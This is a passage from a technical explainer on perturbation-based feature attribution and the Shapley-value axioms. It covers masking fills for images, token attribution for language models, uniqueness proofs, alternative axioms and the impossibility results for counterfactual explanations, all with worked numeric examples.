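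Petsiuk and colleagues use a coarse grid because masking pixels independently can change the output erratically and would allow 2^50,176 different masks. The grid allows 2^49, about 563 trillion, from which they draw 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another. When a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

Petsiuk and colleagues report better results than occlusion and LIME on tests that delete or insert the highest-ranked pixels first. But on one network, RISE used 8,000 masks, while LIME used 1,000 samples and occlusion used only 441 positions of a 64-pixel-wide patch, moved 8 pixels at a time. Some of RISE's advantage may therefore come from the extra model calls. Some of its maps remain noisy, and Petsiuk and colleagues mention the heavy computation.

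### What to put in the hole

These methods mostly use baseline removal, filling a region of the image with grey, black or a blur. The network still responds to the filled region as part of the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background "balloon". *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) found that some trained agents confused the blurred patch with the target they were supposed to reach, and so took the fill from an average of many frames instead.

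The resulting errors can consistently favour one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows that masking unimportant parts of medical images pushes predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour remains visible. An analyst who calculates attributions from these predictions would credit the tumour diagnosis partly to regions that contain no evidence of a tumour.

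A fill that blends in may instead fail to remove the information. If a blurred patch is small, a good classifier can use the surroundings to make up for the missing detail. LIME first divides a picture into segments of similar pixels. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring the removed segments and finds that filling each with its own mean colour hides much less than using one colour for all of them. The problem is worse with smaller segments, because their colour is already nearly uniform. A region may then get a low attribution only because its fill resembled the original.

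*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* fills the gap with an inpainting model, which generates a plausible continuation of the rest of the picture. This comes close to conditional removal and has the same drawback. If most of a dog is visible, the inpainting model may restore the missing part, which then gets little credit even if the classifier relied on it heavily. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the artificial fill but adjusts each masked picture's influence on the map according to how ordinary the picture looks.

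A vision transformer needs no fill because it divides the picture into small squares, called tokens, and can process the rest when some are left out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which such models still classify the picture correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs a complete grid of pixels, makes plausible but wrong predictions for the masked versions.

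### Deleting and replacing words

In the film review "The film was not good", deleting "not" leaves a correct sentence with the opposite meaning, so the change in a classifier's rating clearly shows the word's effect. Deleting "was" or "good" instead leaves "The film not good" or "The film was not". LIME and Shapley methods also remove several words at once, which produces inputs such as "film not". Training data contain few such fragments, so the classifier's response to them may reveal little about how it uses the words in a real review. These fragments are the text equivalent of the unrealistic inputs that marginal removal creates.

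Replacing the word with a neutral marker keeps the other words in their positions, but the marker may be just as unfamiliar to the model. Replacing the word with a similar one usually keeps the grammar intact, but it shows how sensitive the output is to the choice of word, much as a gradient does for a numerical input, while deletion shows the effect of having the word there at all. For example, changing "good" to "great" may barely affect the rating, even though the rating depends on "good".

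Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over all possible replacements. A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a prompt p and an answer r, the attribution of a token in the prompt is

log [ P(r given p) / P(r given p with that token unknown) ]

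To compute the denominator, they try every token in the model's vocabulary at that position and weight each result by the token's probability given the rest of the prompt, so fragments get little weight. This is EXPLAIN's information score with conditional instead of marginal removal.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris" has a probability of 0.9. If that probability averages 0.03 when the country is unknown, "France" gets a score of log(0.9/0.03) = log 30, or about 3.4 with natural logarithms. A token that the rest of the prompt makes almost certain gets a score close to zero, because the average then consists almost entirely of the original prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, computing the average directly would take 100,000 evaluations for each token in the prompt.

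### Which output of a language model to explain

A classifier returns a number, but a language model returns text, so the analyst must first turn the answer into a number.

| Explained output | What the analyst needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one token | Token probabilities | Covers only one piece of the answer |
| Likelihood of a fixed answer | Token probabilities | Can fall when only the wording would change |
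| Similarity between answers | The text of the answers | Depends on the similarity measure, and answers vary by chance |

The likelihood of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a likelihood of about 0.005. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which in this example would be 0.9 at any length. Computing the likelihood of a fixed answer involves no random sampling, because the model only has to score the answer.

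Companies that offer a model over the internet do not always disclose these probabilities. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, use only the text of the answers and measure how similar two answers are in meaning. "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" then counts as nearly the same as "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested", although the likelihoods of these two fixed answers could be very different. A similarity score can also be too high if two almost identical answers recommend different doses.

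Most language models sample their answers, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. Rauba and colleagues draw many answers to the original prompt, then many more after replacing one token with a close neighbour. A token matters if answers to the two prompts differ more than answers to the original prompt differ among themselves. In one legal-advice example, the answers depended on the person's name, which was irrelevant to the question. Testing every token in a 100-token prompt, with five neighbours per token and 20 answers per neighbour, would take 10,000 answers.

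### Grouping the prompt and counting the calls

Treating a sentence, a paragraph or a listed fact as one feature reduces the cost and avoids most ungrammatical inputs. Even so, 20 sentences have 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets. The table assumes that each call takes one second:

| Method for 20 sentences | Calls | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, repeating calls for the same subset | 20,971,520 | 243 days |
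| Shapley values, evaluating each subset once | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| Linear surrogate fitted to 300 random subsets | 300 | 5 minutes |
| Shapley values within a moving window of three sentences | 144 | 2.4 minutes |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 21 | 21 seconds |

With 300 random subsets, each sentence is present in about 150 and absent from the rest. If the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of a coefficient is about 0.1 × √(2/150) = 0.012. This is precise enough to find a sentence that changes the output by 0.1, but not to rank sentences whose effects differ by 0.01.

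Grouping also hides detail. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that fits a linear surrogate to sentences, and objects that one sentence may contain several facts. For example, a doctor reading a recommendation for a migraine drug may want to trace "liver toxicity" separately from "migraine frequency".

### Which axioms survive random answers?

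The Shapley value's axioms assume that v(S) is one fixed number. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines what happens when each call to the language model may return a different answer, and compares four implementations. The standard one calls the model again whenever the Shapley formula needs v(S), while the cached one stores the first result for each subset and reuses it. The moving-window one computes Shapley values among neighbouring features, keeping all features outside the window in the prompt, and averages the results. The last removes one feature at a time.

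| Implementation | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving window | No | No | Yes |
| Removing one feature | No | Yes | Yes |

Symmetry requires that features with equal effects receive equal attributions. The axiom about sums of games is left out because the application never adds games.

The standard version loses efficiency because the formula uses v(S) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two calls to the model can return different values. With two symptoms, fever and rash, half of v(fever) counts towards fever and the same half counts against rash. If one call returns 0.6 and the other 0.7, the two halves don't cancel, and the total is off by 0.05. Averaging several answers per subset reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. The last two versions would fail efficiency even with a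 deterministic model. In their proof for the moving window, Naudot and colleagues use a four-player game worth 2 in total and list attributions of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. Their algorithm gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2, but the conclusion holds, because these add up to 3.25 rather than 2 and two players with identical roles get 1 and 3/4.

The "yes" entries for symmetry and dummy promise less than they seem to. Naudot and colleagues state that these axioms apply only if the observed results are equal for every subset. When answers are random, a symptom with no influence on the model will still change the observed results by chance. Suppose rash is such a symptom, and the cache holds 0.50 for no symptoms, 0.80 for fever, 0.54 for rash and 0.82 for both. The Shapley values are

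fever: ½ · (0.30 + 0.28) = 0.29

rash: ½ · (0.04 + 0.02) = 0.03

The attributions add up to exactly 0.82 − 0.50, so efficiency holds, but the irrelevant symptom gets 0.03 rather than 0. The cached version satisfies the axioms for the stored numbers, which are one random sample of the model's behaviour. Averaging 25 answers before storing each number would cut the typical error to a fifth, but would take 25 times as many model calls. Naudot and colleagues also warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is.

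For their measurements, they listed symptoms from a public dataset in a prompt and asked GPT-4.1 mini for the most likely disease. Each symptom was a feature, and the value of a subset was the similarity between the model's answer to that subset and its answer to the full list. They ran the model at a temperature of 0.2, which allows limited randomness, and repeated the comparison at a temperature of 0 with a fixed seed. Across different numbers of symptoms, the cached version's attributions stayed close to the standard version's most consistently. Attributions from removing one symptom at a time fluctuated most, and those from a window of three fell in between. Running times for four to ten symptoms grew exponentially for the standard and cached versions and roughly linearly for the other two. They present the results as graphs, without stating the values.

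With ten symptoms, the standard version takes 10,240 calls and the cached one 1,024, so caching is an easy choice. The similarity results are harder to interpret because the reference is itself a random run, so a method can deviate from it without being wrong. The comparison also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the attributions and so misses some failures of efficiency.

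### Perturbation against methods that look inside

Some recent methods avoid repeated calls to the language model. Xiao and colleagues compute exact Shapley values for a simpler predictor, which finds similar passages in the context and predicts the next token by a vote among them. They report 11–23% higher accuracy than earlier methods on two benchmarks for tracing answers to tokens. But the language model may rely on different tokens than the simpler predictor, so the values may not be exact for it.

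Yuan and colleagues trace how information passes between tokens inside models that take both a picture and text. They use perturbation only to divide credit between the picture as a whole and the text as a whole. Suppose masking the picture lowers the log-likelihood of the answer by 6, masking the text lowers it by 10, and masking both lowers it by 12. With only two groups, four evaluations are enough to compute the exact Shapley values, which are ½ · (6 + 12 − 10) = 4 for the picture and 8 for the text.

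They compared their method, VTRACE, with seven others on six benchmarks of visual reasoning. The main test used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. For each question they generated one answer, kept it fixed, and had every method rank the input tokens. They then removed the tokens in ranked order, or restored them in that order, and tracked the normalised likelihood of the answer. A good ranking gives a high average likelihood when restoring tokens and a low one when removing them. These are the results on MMStar, one of the benchmarks, for ReAGent, which perturbs the input, and for two methods that use the model's internals:

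| Method | Picture only: restoring | Picture only: removing | Picture and text: restoring | Picture and text: removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.505 | 0.458 | 0.371 | 0.325 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |

For picture and text together, ReAGent was the weakest of the eight methods on this benchmark. Yuan and colleagues report that, across all six benchmarks, VTRACE improved the average result by 7.1% for restoring tokens and by 18.0% for removing them. Part of that gain may come from the test's design, because VTRACE balances the picture against the text by the change in the answer's likelihood, which the test also measures. ReAGent's result is weak evidence against perturbation in general, because ReAGent was the only perturbation method in the comparison and most existing token methods were developed for text-only models.

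## Which axioms single out the Shapley value, and what do they leave open?

An attribution rule takes a value function v and returns a number φi(v) for each feature i. Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies four conditions, which Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, restate for prediction models. With N for the set of all features, they are:

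| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The attributions φi(v) sum to v(N) − v(∅) |
| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φi(v) = φj(v) |
| Dummy | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φi(v) = 0 |
| Linearity | φ(a·v + b·w) = a·φ(v) + b·φ(w) for all value functions v and w and all numbers a and b |

Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom each concern a single value function. Linearity relates the attributions for different value functions, and the uniqueness proof depends on it.

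### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The proof breaks v into simple games. For a non-empty set T of features, the simple game uT has the value 1 if S contains every member of T and 0 otherwise, like a logical AND of the features in T. Any v with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games:

v(S) = Σ cT · uT(S), summed over all non-empty sets T

If v(∅) is not 0, we first subtract it from every set's value. This changes no attribution, since every feature is a dummy in a constant game. We then find the weights by working up from the smallest sets. The weight of a single feature is v(i), and the weight of a pair is v(i, j) minus the two single weights. These weights are the interactions that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used to derive IME.

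The axioms leave no choice on any single term cT · uT. Features outside T never change its value, so the dummy axiom gives them 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. The shares must sum to cT by efficiency, so each is cT/|T|. Linearity then adds up the terms:

φi(v) = Σ cT / |T|, summed over all sets T that contain i

At most one rule can therefore satisfy the four axioms. The average over feature orders satisfies them, so it is that rule. For example, in every order the contributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), and a dummy feature contributes nothing.

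For the function "x1 OR x2" at (1, 1), with 0 as the baseline, v is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set. Each single feature has weight 1, and the pair has weight 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. These weights are the coefficients in the identity x1 OR x2 = x1 + x2 − x1·x2. The Shapley value splits the pair's weight equally, so each feature gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

Each axiom is needed, because dropping any one of them lets in other rules. Suppose a fire alarm sounds if someone presses a button or if heat sensors A and B both trip. A spare switch is wired in but does nothing. All four inputs are on, and the baseline is off:

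| Rule | Button | Sensor A | Sensor B | Switch | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | None |
| Remove one input from the full set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Efficiency |
| Add inputs in the order A, B, button, switch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Symmetry |
| Equal shares for all inputs | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Dummy |
| Equal shares for inputs that have an effect | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | Linearity |

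Biccari and colleagues extend the theorem to models that predict several numbers at once, such as a panel of blood markers. The same axioms then require a separate Shapley value for each output, so any rule that moves credit between outputs breaks at least one axiom.

### SHAP's three properties

Lundberg and Lee derive the Shapley value from a different set of axioms. Local accuracy, which is the same as efficiency, requires the attributions and the output with no features known to sum to the prediction. Missingness requires an attribution of 0 for any component that the instance lacks, such as a word that does not occur in the text, so it adds no constraint when every component is present.

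Under consistency, if feature i contributes at least as much to every set S in model f′ as it does in model f, then its attribution in f′ must be at least as large as in f. If its contributions are identical in both models, this condition holds in both directions, so its attributions must be equal. A feature's attribution can therefore depend only on its own marginal contributions.

This requirement can replace both linearity and the dummy axiom. In x1 + x2 − x1·x2, the term x2 doesn't affect the contributions of x1, so x1 must get the same attribution as in the smaller model x1 − x1·x2. The contributions of x2 in the smaller model are the same as in the model −x1·x2, where symmetry and efficiency give each feature −1/2. So x2 gets −1/2 in the smaller model. That model outputs 0 both at (1, 1) and at the baseline, so its attributions must sum to 0, and x1 gets +1/2 in both it and the original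 model. This matches the answer above, and no step used linearity. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that efficiency, symmetry and a condition equivalent to consistency always single out the Shapley value.

Lundberg and Lee leave symmetry off their list because they believe that consistency implies it. Van Batenburg disproves this with a rule that removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in the output. Suppose a model outputs 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either and 3 with both. If x1 is removed first, it gets 3 − 1 = 2 and x2 gets the remaining 1, although the two features play identical roles. The rule satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, so it also refutes Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that every method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency. Van Batenburg corrects the theorem by adding a fourth property,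 symmetry, which applies only to the components that the instance contains.

The repair doesn't change SHAP's attributions, which were already symmetric, but it makes explicit a premise that some people reject. Asymmetric Shapley values are designed without symmetry and count only the orders in which causes come before effects.

### Axioms about the model itself

In 2017 Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, and justified it with axioms about the model f rather than about v. Their sensitivity axiom requires that if an instance differs from the baseline in exactly one feature and the two predictions differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A plain gradient violates this axiom when the output is flat at the instance, as sin(x) is at x = π/2.

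When removing a feature means setting it to its baseline value, sensitivity follows from Shapley's axioms. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature, the other features get 0, so by efficiency that feature gets the whole difference in prediction. Sarpong and Commey word the axiom more broadly, requiring a non-zero attribution for any feature that changes the prediction. The Shapley value fails that version because a feature's positive and negative contributions can cancel.

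Their other axiom, implementation invariance, requires two models that return the same output for every input to get the same attributions. A method that only queries the model satisfies this axiom because it receives identical outputs from both, though with random sampling the two explanations may still differ by chance. Methods that read a model's internals can violate it, as does the version of TreeSHAP that depends on the tree's arrangement.

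Implementation invariance applies only to models that agree on every possible input. If two features, x1 and x2, are always equal in the data, a model that returns x1 and a model that returns x2 agree on every real case but not on inputs that combine features from different cases. Marginal removal gives all the credit to x1 in the first model and to x2 in the second, and the axiom permits this.

### One theorem, many Shapley values

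Shapley's theorem fixes the attributions once v is given, but it does not help to choose v. For "x1 OR x2" at (1, 1), three ways of removing features give these results:

| Removed features take their values from | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The baseline (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| One of the four baselines, picked at random | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Every row gives the Shapley value of its own v and satisfies all four axioms. The last row uses marginal removal with fair coins, and its result is the average of the results for the four baselines, (1/2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4.

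Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, catalogue such variants and conclude that their number makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". They also explain that a method can satisfy axioms its attributions seem to violate, because the axioms hold for the game v while users read them as properties of the model f. For example, under conditional removal, a feature that f ignores can receive credit because it is not a dummy in v.

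Linearity can fail in the same way. In their example, nearly all cases have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, and one extremely rare case has x = y = 5. In that rare case, if each model lists only the feature it uses, a model that returns y² gives y an attribution of 22.5, and a model that returns x gives x an attribution of 4. For the sum of the two models, with both features listed, conditional removal gives each feature 13.25, rather than 4 for x and 22.5 for y, because either value alone is enough to identify the rare case. Linearity fails here because the list of features changes. If the list stays the same, linearity holds, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages.

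They also tested conditional removal on data from 442 diabetes patients, using a linear model that uses only three of ten features. The seven unused features still received non-zero attributions. The estimate of v averages over patients who match exactly on the known features, which works poorly for continuous measurements. If a tiny amount of noise makes every value unique, any one feature identifies the patient. The first feature in each order then gets the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average, so all ten features receive identical attributions. Counting patients within a tenth or a fifth of a standard deviation as matches reduces the problem, but the two settings give different attributions. This sensitivity to matching is evidence against exact matching more than against conditional removal, for which Aas and colleagues and others have built better estimators.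 However, even a perfect estimator would give credit to the unused features.

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the Shapley value with baseline removal, which they call Baseline Shapley, and support it with its own uniqueness result. The four classical axioms do not single it out when they are stated about f, because Integrated Gradients also satisfies them. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's distance from the baseline by the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to x. The two methods can give different attributions, and of the further axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi discuss, one favours Baseline Shapley and another favours Integrated Gradients.

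Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. Suppose someone pays 40% tax on income above €50,000 and has €40,000 in wages and €20,000 in rent. The tax is €4,000. Either income alone would be tax-free, so Baseline Shapley attributes €2,000 to each. Integrated Gradients attributes €2,667 to wages and €1,333 to rent, as proportionality requires.

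Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature's value never lowers the output, it never lowers that feature's attribution either. Two resistors in parallel, for example, have a combined resistance of x1·x2/(x1 + x2). With 1 ohm each, the total is 0.5 ohms, and Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both attribute 0.25 to each resistor. If we raise the first to 3 ohms, the total rises to 0.75. Baseline Shapley now attributes 0.375 to each resistor, but under Integrated Gradients the first resistor's attribution falls to 0.1875, which violates the axiom.

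Baseline Shapley suits someone who wants the attribution to move in the same direction as the input. Someone dividing a tax bill between two sources of income has more reason to choose Integrated Gradients. Either way, the user must still choose a baseline, and in the OR example the attribution is either 1/2 or 0 depending on that choice.

### What linearity discards

Linearity lets software explain a random forest tree by tree and add up the results. Sundararajan and Najmi also defend it in principle, arguing that an attribution imposes a linear form on the model and so should preserve any linear structure already there. The usual objection is that someone who explains a single model never adds value functions, so the axiom has no clear justification beyond convenience. Kumar and colleagues (2020) and Yan and Procaccia (2021) questioned whether the axiom is necessary. Li, Liu and colleagues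 (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, argue that it does harm.

With ten features and v(∅) set to 0, a value function consists of 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 free numbers. A linear rule reduces these to ten attributions, so there are at least 1,013 independent ways to change v without changing any attribution. Any combination of these changes, however large, also leaves the attributions the same.

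Shapley values can stay the same when the best order for adding features changes. Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 add 3, 2 and 1 to the output whatever else is present, so these are their Shapley values. Now raise v by 5 for two sets only, feature 2 alone and features 1 and 3 together. The Shapley values remain 3, 2 and 1, because the two sets are complements and an equal change to a set and its complement has no effect on Shapley values. Li and colleagues score an order by its inclusion AUC, the sum of v after each feature is added. Before the change, the order 1, 2, 3 is best, with 3 + 5 + 6 = 14. After it, the order 2, 1, 3 scores 7 + 5 + 6 = 18, while the order given by the Shapley values still scores 14.

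Li and colleagues prove a general version for three or more features. They divide all possible orders into at least two groups. For any of these groups, any value function can be changed so that its Shapley values stay the same but every best order falls in that group. The Shapley values alone are therefore not enough to determine which group contains the best order. Several other negative results, including one by Bilodeau and colleagues, rely on the same loss of information.

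They also give two value functions on four players. Ranking the players by Shapley value gives the best possible order for each function but the worst possible order for their sum, where it scores −30 and the best order scores 0. They found the example immediately by random search. Its values are arbitrary integers with no pattern that a trained model would be likely to show, so it is weak evidence about real explanations.

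Some of this loss would occur under any rule, because ten numbers cannot preserve 1,023 in any usable way. Nonlinear rules therefore also give many different value functions the same attributions. With a linear rule, however, the changes that leave the attributions unaffected are the same for every starting value function.

The egalitarian least core, a nonlinear alternative, minimizes the largest shortfall among attributions that sum to the right total. A set's shortfall is the amount by which its value exceeds the sum of its members' attributions. If several solutions tie, the one with the smallest sum of squares is chosen. Li and colleagues prove that the method satisfies efficiency, symmetry and an axiom that implies the dummy axiom. For the fire alarm, it gives 1/2 to the button, 1/4 to each sensor and 0 to the switch. This is at least as easy to defend as the Shapley value's 2/3 for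 the button and 1/6 for each sensor, since the button and the pair of sensors are each enough to sound the alarm.

Young's theorem provides the best reply to the critics. It shows that any rule that keeps efficiency and symmetry but differs from the Shapley value must violate SHAP's consistency. (Li and colleagues use the name "consistency" for a different axiom.) For example, a second alarm might sound when someone presses the button, unless both sensors have tripped. In both alarms, pressing the button turns the sound on unless both sensors have tripped, in which case it makes no difference. The button's marginal contributions are therefore the same in both alarms, and the Shapley value gives it 2/3 each time. The egalitarian least core gives it 1/2 in the original alarm and 2/3 in the second. Anyone who rejects linearity but keeps efficiency and symmetry has to accept that a feature's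 attribution can change even when its effect on the output stays the same.

### When the attributions need not add up

If we drop efficiency, keep linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, and also require that a feature which never lowers v cannot get a negative attribution, we get a family of rules called semi-values. They differ only in how they weight the possible values of q, the probability that each other feature is present. The Banzhaf value uses only q = 1/2. The Shapley value weights every q equally and is the only semi-value that satisfies efficiency.

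Li and colleagues cite experiments in which other semi-values often did better than the Shapley value in practical tasks, such as identifying the training data that help a model. Efficiency does more than rescale the values, although Li and colleagues report that many regard it as a mere normalisation when only the ranking matters. The Banzhaf values for the alarm are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and dividing them by their sum gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which still differ from the Shapley values. In larger games, the Banzhaf and Shapley rankings can differ too.

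A bank that tells an applicant how many points each item took off their score needs figures that add up to the total deduction. Choosing which measurements to keep in a model is a different task, and Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen argued in 2021 that the Shapley axioms can work against it. Suppose either of two identical sensors adds 6 points of accuracy, using both still adds only 6, and a third, unrelated sensor adds 4. Their Shapley values are 3, 3 and 4. Someone who can afford only one sensor and picks the one with the highest value gains 4 points instead of 6.

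Dropping efficiency does not solve this. Crediting each sensor with what it adds on its own gives 6, 6 and 4, so someone who can afford two would buy the identical pair and gain 6 points instead of 10. The best order is one of the pair, then the unrelated sensor, then the duplicate. No rule that satisfies symmetry can produce that order, including the nonlinear rules that Li and colleagues propose, because it must give the identical sensors equal scores and so cannot place the third between them. A fixed list of attributions cannot take account of which sensors have already been chosen, as this task requires.

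### Axioms that cannot hold together

Exactly one rule satisfies Shapley's four axioms. Researchers have also proposed axioms for counterfactual explanations, but no method can satisfy all of them together. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "if your income had been $35,000, the bank would have approved the loan". It contains feature values instead of attributions, and a single instance can have several such explanations.

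Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, state nine axioms for methods of this kind, which they call explainers:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every instance gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Instances with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the instance has |
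| Coreness | It contains only values shared by all instances with that decision |
| Sceptical validity | Changing exactly these values, in any way, changes the decision |
| Novelty | It contains only values that the instance lacks |
| Strong validity | No instance with these values gets the original decision |
| Weak validity | Putting these values into the instance changes the decision |

They prove that no explainer can combine success with any of the following:

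- non-triviality and coreness
- feasibility and sceptical validity
- novelty and strong validity
- non-triviality, feasibility and novelty
- feasibility and weak validity
- non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility
- non-triviality, equivalence and novelty

Two of these conflicts follow from the definitions. A non-empty explanation cannot consist only of values the instance has and also only of values it lacks, and setting an instance's features to the values they already have leaves it unchanged. The bank that grants loans only to applicants with a steady income and a clean record illustrates most of the other conflicts.

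Ana has a steady income and a bad record, while Ben has no steady income and a clean record. The bank refuses both, so under equivalence they must get the same explanation. Novelty rules out any value that either of them has. Together they have all four possible values, so the explanation must be empty. It must also be empty under feasibility, because they have no value in common. So no value is shared by all refused applicants, and the explanation is empty under coreness too.

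The conflict between novelty and strong validity matters more in practice. "A clean record" would reverse the decision for Ana, but it does not guarantee a loan, since the bank refuses Ben despite his clean record. Only "a steady income and a clean record" guarantees a loan, but under novelty the explanation cannot mention income, because Ana already has a steady one.

Feasibility and sceptical validity can clash only if some feature has at least three values. In an example from Amgoud and Cooper, the day is freezing, a friend likes reading, and a program suggests the cinema. Hot weather would change the suggestion to the beach, but mild weather would leave it unchanged. There is no part of the description for which every change gives a different suggestion.

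Success appears in all seven conflicts because an explainer that never returns anything satisfies the other eight axioms. Satisfying many of these axioms is therefore no sign of quality. Some hold vacuously even when the explainer does return something. For example, Amgoud and Cooper prove that any explainer satisfying novelty and non-triviality also satisfies sceptical validity, because the instance does not have the values that would be changed.

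They show that compatible sets of axioms lead to five types of explanation. For Ana's refusal these are:

| Type | Axioms that define it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, non-triviality | None |
| Local necessary reason | Feasibility, sceptical validity | Her bad record |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong validity | A steady income and a clean record |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, strong validity | None |
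| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, weak validity | A clean record |

Nearly all existing explainers produce credulous sufficient reasons, usually the one closest to the instance. These always exist, but they may involve something the person cannot change, such as their age. Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because one short statement covers every replacement value. They base this on earlier findings that people prefer short explanations, and did not test the five types on users.

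The types also differ in how hard they are to check with model queries alone. One query is enough to confirm a credulous sufficient reason. Confirming a global sufficient reason that fixes two of 20 yes-or-no features takes 262,144 queries, one for each combination of the other 18.

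## How can an axiomatic framework be used to test explanation methods?

To test the attributions that a program actually produces, one has to decide which properties good explanations share and then check whether the attributions have them.

Robnik-Sikonja and Bohanec list thirteen properties for judging explanations, of which four describe a method and nine describe a single explanation. Christoph Molnar goes through the list in *Properties of Explanations*, a section of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, and warns that it is not clear how to measure all of them.

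| Property | Question | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | | |
| Expressive power | What form do the explanations take (rules, trees, weighted sums)? | No, one can only describe it |
| Translucency | How far does the method rely on the model's internals? | Roughly; zero for perturbation methods |
| Portability | For which kinds of model does it work? | Yes, by listing them |
| Algorithmic complexity | How much computation does it need? | Yes |
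| **Single explanations** | | |
| Accuracy | How well does the explanation predict new cases? | Yes, if it makes predictions |
| Fidelity | How closely does it match the model's output? | Yes, if it makes predictions |
| Consistency | How alike are the explanations of two models that predict alike? | Yes, but a low value may be right |
| Stability | How alike are the explanations of similar instances? | Yes, once "similar" has a definition |
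| Comprehensibility | How well do people understand it? | Only by proxies or user studies |
| Certainty | Does it show how sure the model is? | By inspection |
| Degree of importance | Does it show which parts matter most? | By inspection |
| Novelty | Does it show that the instance is unlike the training data? | By inspection |
| Representativeness | How many instances does it cover? | Yes, by counting |

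Some of the measurable properties are hard to interpret. Two models can make nearly the same predictions from different features, and their explanations should then differ, so low consistency is not always a fault. Comprehensibility is very important but depends on the audience. Researchers can measure it by counting the features with non-zero weights, or by testing how well people predict the model's output after reading the explanation.

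An explanation method can be unstable because it reacts strongly to a small change in the instance, or because it samples at random and returns a different explanation even when the instance stays the same. A single stability score does not distinguish between these causes, but Honegger has a separate axiom for the second.

### Identity, separability and stability

Honegger wrote the thesis with anacision, a German consultancy whose clients wanted accurate predictions, for example of machine failures, that they could also understand. The framework applies to any method that gives each feature a number, called an attribution. An object is one row of a dataset together with the model's prediction for it, and its explanation is the list of attributions.

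| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identical objects must have identical explanations | d(xa, xb) = 0 ⟹ d(εa, εb) = 0 |
| Separability | Non-identical objects must not have identical explanations | d(xa, xb) ≠ 0 ⟹ d(εa, εb) > 0 |
| Stability, when the model predicts a number | Similar objects must have similar explanations | ρj > 0 for every object j |
| Stability, when the model predicts a class | Similar objects must have similar explanations | p(xa) = p(xb) = i ⟹ c(εa) = c(εb) = cluster i |

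Here xa is the feature list of object a, εa is its explanation and d is a distance. ρj is a rank correlation, p(xa) is the predicted class, and c(εa) is the cluster of explanations that contains εa.

To illustrate the identity axiom, Honegger imagines a user asking twice why a house costs 20,000 more than average. The first answer cites the size and the pool, the second the location and the garage, and the user cannot tell which to believe. However, if an explanation method is a mathematical function, it always returns the same value for the same input and so satisfies the axiom trivially, as Gawantka, Just and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations*. The axiom can only test a method if each run of the program is treated as a separate explanation.

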